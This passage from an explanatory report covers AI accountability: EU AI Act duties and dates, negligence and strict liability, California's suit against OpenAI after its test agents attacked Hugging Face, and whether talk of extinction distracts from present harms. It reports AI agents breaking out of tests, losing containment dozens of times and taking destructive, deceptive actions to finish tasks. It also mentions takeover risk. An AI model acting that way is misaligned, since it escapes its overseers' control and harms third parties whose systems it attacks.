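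Incident reporting helps under either view because both sides lack the same data. Reports would be far more useful if companies also had to state how many runs went well. Independent investigators can then examine the managers' decisions along with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's July agreement with its investigators mostly prevented this.

Liability gives companies a financial reason to take precautions, but it depends on the other two measures. A victim can't sue a company without knowing that its agents were responsible, and in the RubyGems case that took months to emerge. Liability also works badly when a criminal can't be found or a disaster costs more than the company is worth. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social measures have more influence on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover, because no court could restrain a system that was already too powerful to stop.

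### What does European law require?

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to developers, which it calls providers, and operators, which it calls deployers. Operators' heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what operators of such systems must do. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps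 make decisions about them.

These duties fit overreliance closely. Under the Act, an operator like Idaho's disability benefits office would have to give its reviewers the authority to question the computer's result. But the duties don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Whom the rules cover | What the rules concern | When they apply |
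|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation for all, plus risk reduction for the most capable models | Since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Developers and operators | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or of children | Since December 2, 2026 |
| Developers and operators of high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring, education and public benefits | From December 2, 2027 |
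| Developers and operators of high-risk systems | AI in products that already have safety rules, such as many medical devices | From August 2, 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

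The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also weakened a duty to train staff. Developers and operators previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This change may matter less than the delay to the rules on oversight, since a course did little to protect the doctors in Pakistan.

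The same law is unusually clear about how developers and operators share responsibility for one kind of misuse. A developer may not sell a system designed to make the banned sexual images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. An operator breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make them, so it doesn't cover producing such an image by accident or using a poorly protected system for lawful work.

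Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has also required developers of the most capable models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements about three weeks after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents.

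It is unclear how much difference these duties would have made in July. The Act largely exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, and most of the agents involved ran on such a model. The Act also excludes military systems such as Maven. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people have written, so the Act would probably not cover Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS. A government that wants to prevent another Robodebt needs rules for automated decisions in general.

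### Can a company be liable if its model misbehaved?

A court doesn't have to choose between blaming OpenAI and blaming its models. A model has no money and can't be sued, so the legal question is what the company did. In a negligence case, the person suing normally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this led to a kind of harm it should have foreseen. A haulage firm that sends out a lorry with failing brakes can't excuse itself by saying that the brakes caused the crash. Similarly, a company that knows its models tend to break out of tests should have guarded against a break-out.

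Under strict liability, a company has to pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives, for example. If AI is dangerous mainly through its operators, and careful ones can avoid nearly all the harm, negligence law should compensate most victims, because somebody will have been careless. If careful operators will still have serious incidents, those victims get nothing under negligence law, and the case for strict liability becomes stronger. Florida's June suit over ChatGPT included both kinds of claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

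California used other laws when it sued OpenAI on November 16. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

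But California Attorney General Bonta's argument depends on the models being badly behaved. He alleges that OpenAI knew they could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete their tasks. Weak containment would have been much easier to excuse if OpenAI had had good reason to expect the models to stay within their instructions. Evidence of misalignment therefore strengthens the case against the company, as long as the company knew about it.

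The suit claims that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that a public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but didn't provide them. A court could find those promises misleading without deciding why the agents attacked.

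The penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 such incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations if it treated each misled customer as a separate violation. The state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take any profits from the violations, which could cost the company far more.

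OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge how serious they were without the details, which the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide. He says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This is one side's account, and the court has not yet ruled on any of it.

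Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply may not help much, because if every laboratory knew about the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too. Common practice isn't always a defence either. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

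### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think the debate about dangerous systems is itself harmful. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that its products could destroy humanity. In his view, companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and have presented technical progress as almost a law of nature. Journalists then assume that the people who build AI know best, and ask too little about where their claims come from.

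An essay on Flux argues that AI companies sacrifice far less by calling attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they are already doing. Bonta and others similarly suspect that the word "rogue" helps OpenAI avoid blame.

Companies may well benefit from sounding powerful, but that doesn't make the warnings false, and not all of the warnings came from companies. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Stephen Hawking, a physicist, who both raised the alarm years ago, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. The warnings can also hurt the industry. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" as a reason for the court to act against the company.

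A separate question, which researchers can test, is whether such talk distracts people from present harm. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe, about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and then measured how worried participants were about different risks. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a convenient result.

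Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses. Whichever headlines they had seen, people worried much more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce "alertness to present problems".

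This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which reading about extinction makes people forget everything else. But Hoes and Gilardi tested brief exposure to headlines, not years of coverage, and they published in April 2025, more than a year before Coxon's resignation put extinction on the evening news. They also measured worry, and a person can worry about two things at once. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between subjects, and a research funder has to divide its money. The experiments don't show whether warnings of extinction change what lawmakers and funders do.

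Warning people about extinction may also be a poor way to get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around extinction have not led to sustained public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to engage with AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. If they are right, even a campaigner who mainly fears misaligned systems might win more support by talking about present harms.

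The recent changes to European law are weak evidence that concern about future harms distracts lawmakers from present ones. Lawmakers did postpone the rules for welfare, hiring and medical software, while the rules for the most capable models took effect on time. But the European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparations by national governments, and the same law added the ban on sexual images, which addresses a present harm. A better test would compare how a parliament divided its hearings and money between present and future harms before and after Coxon's resignation.
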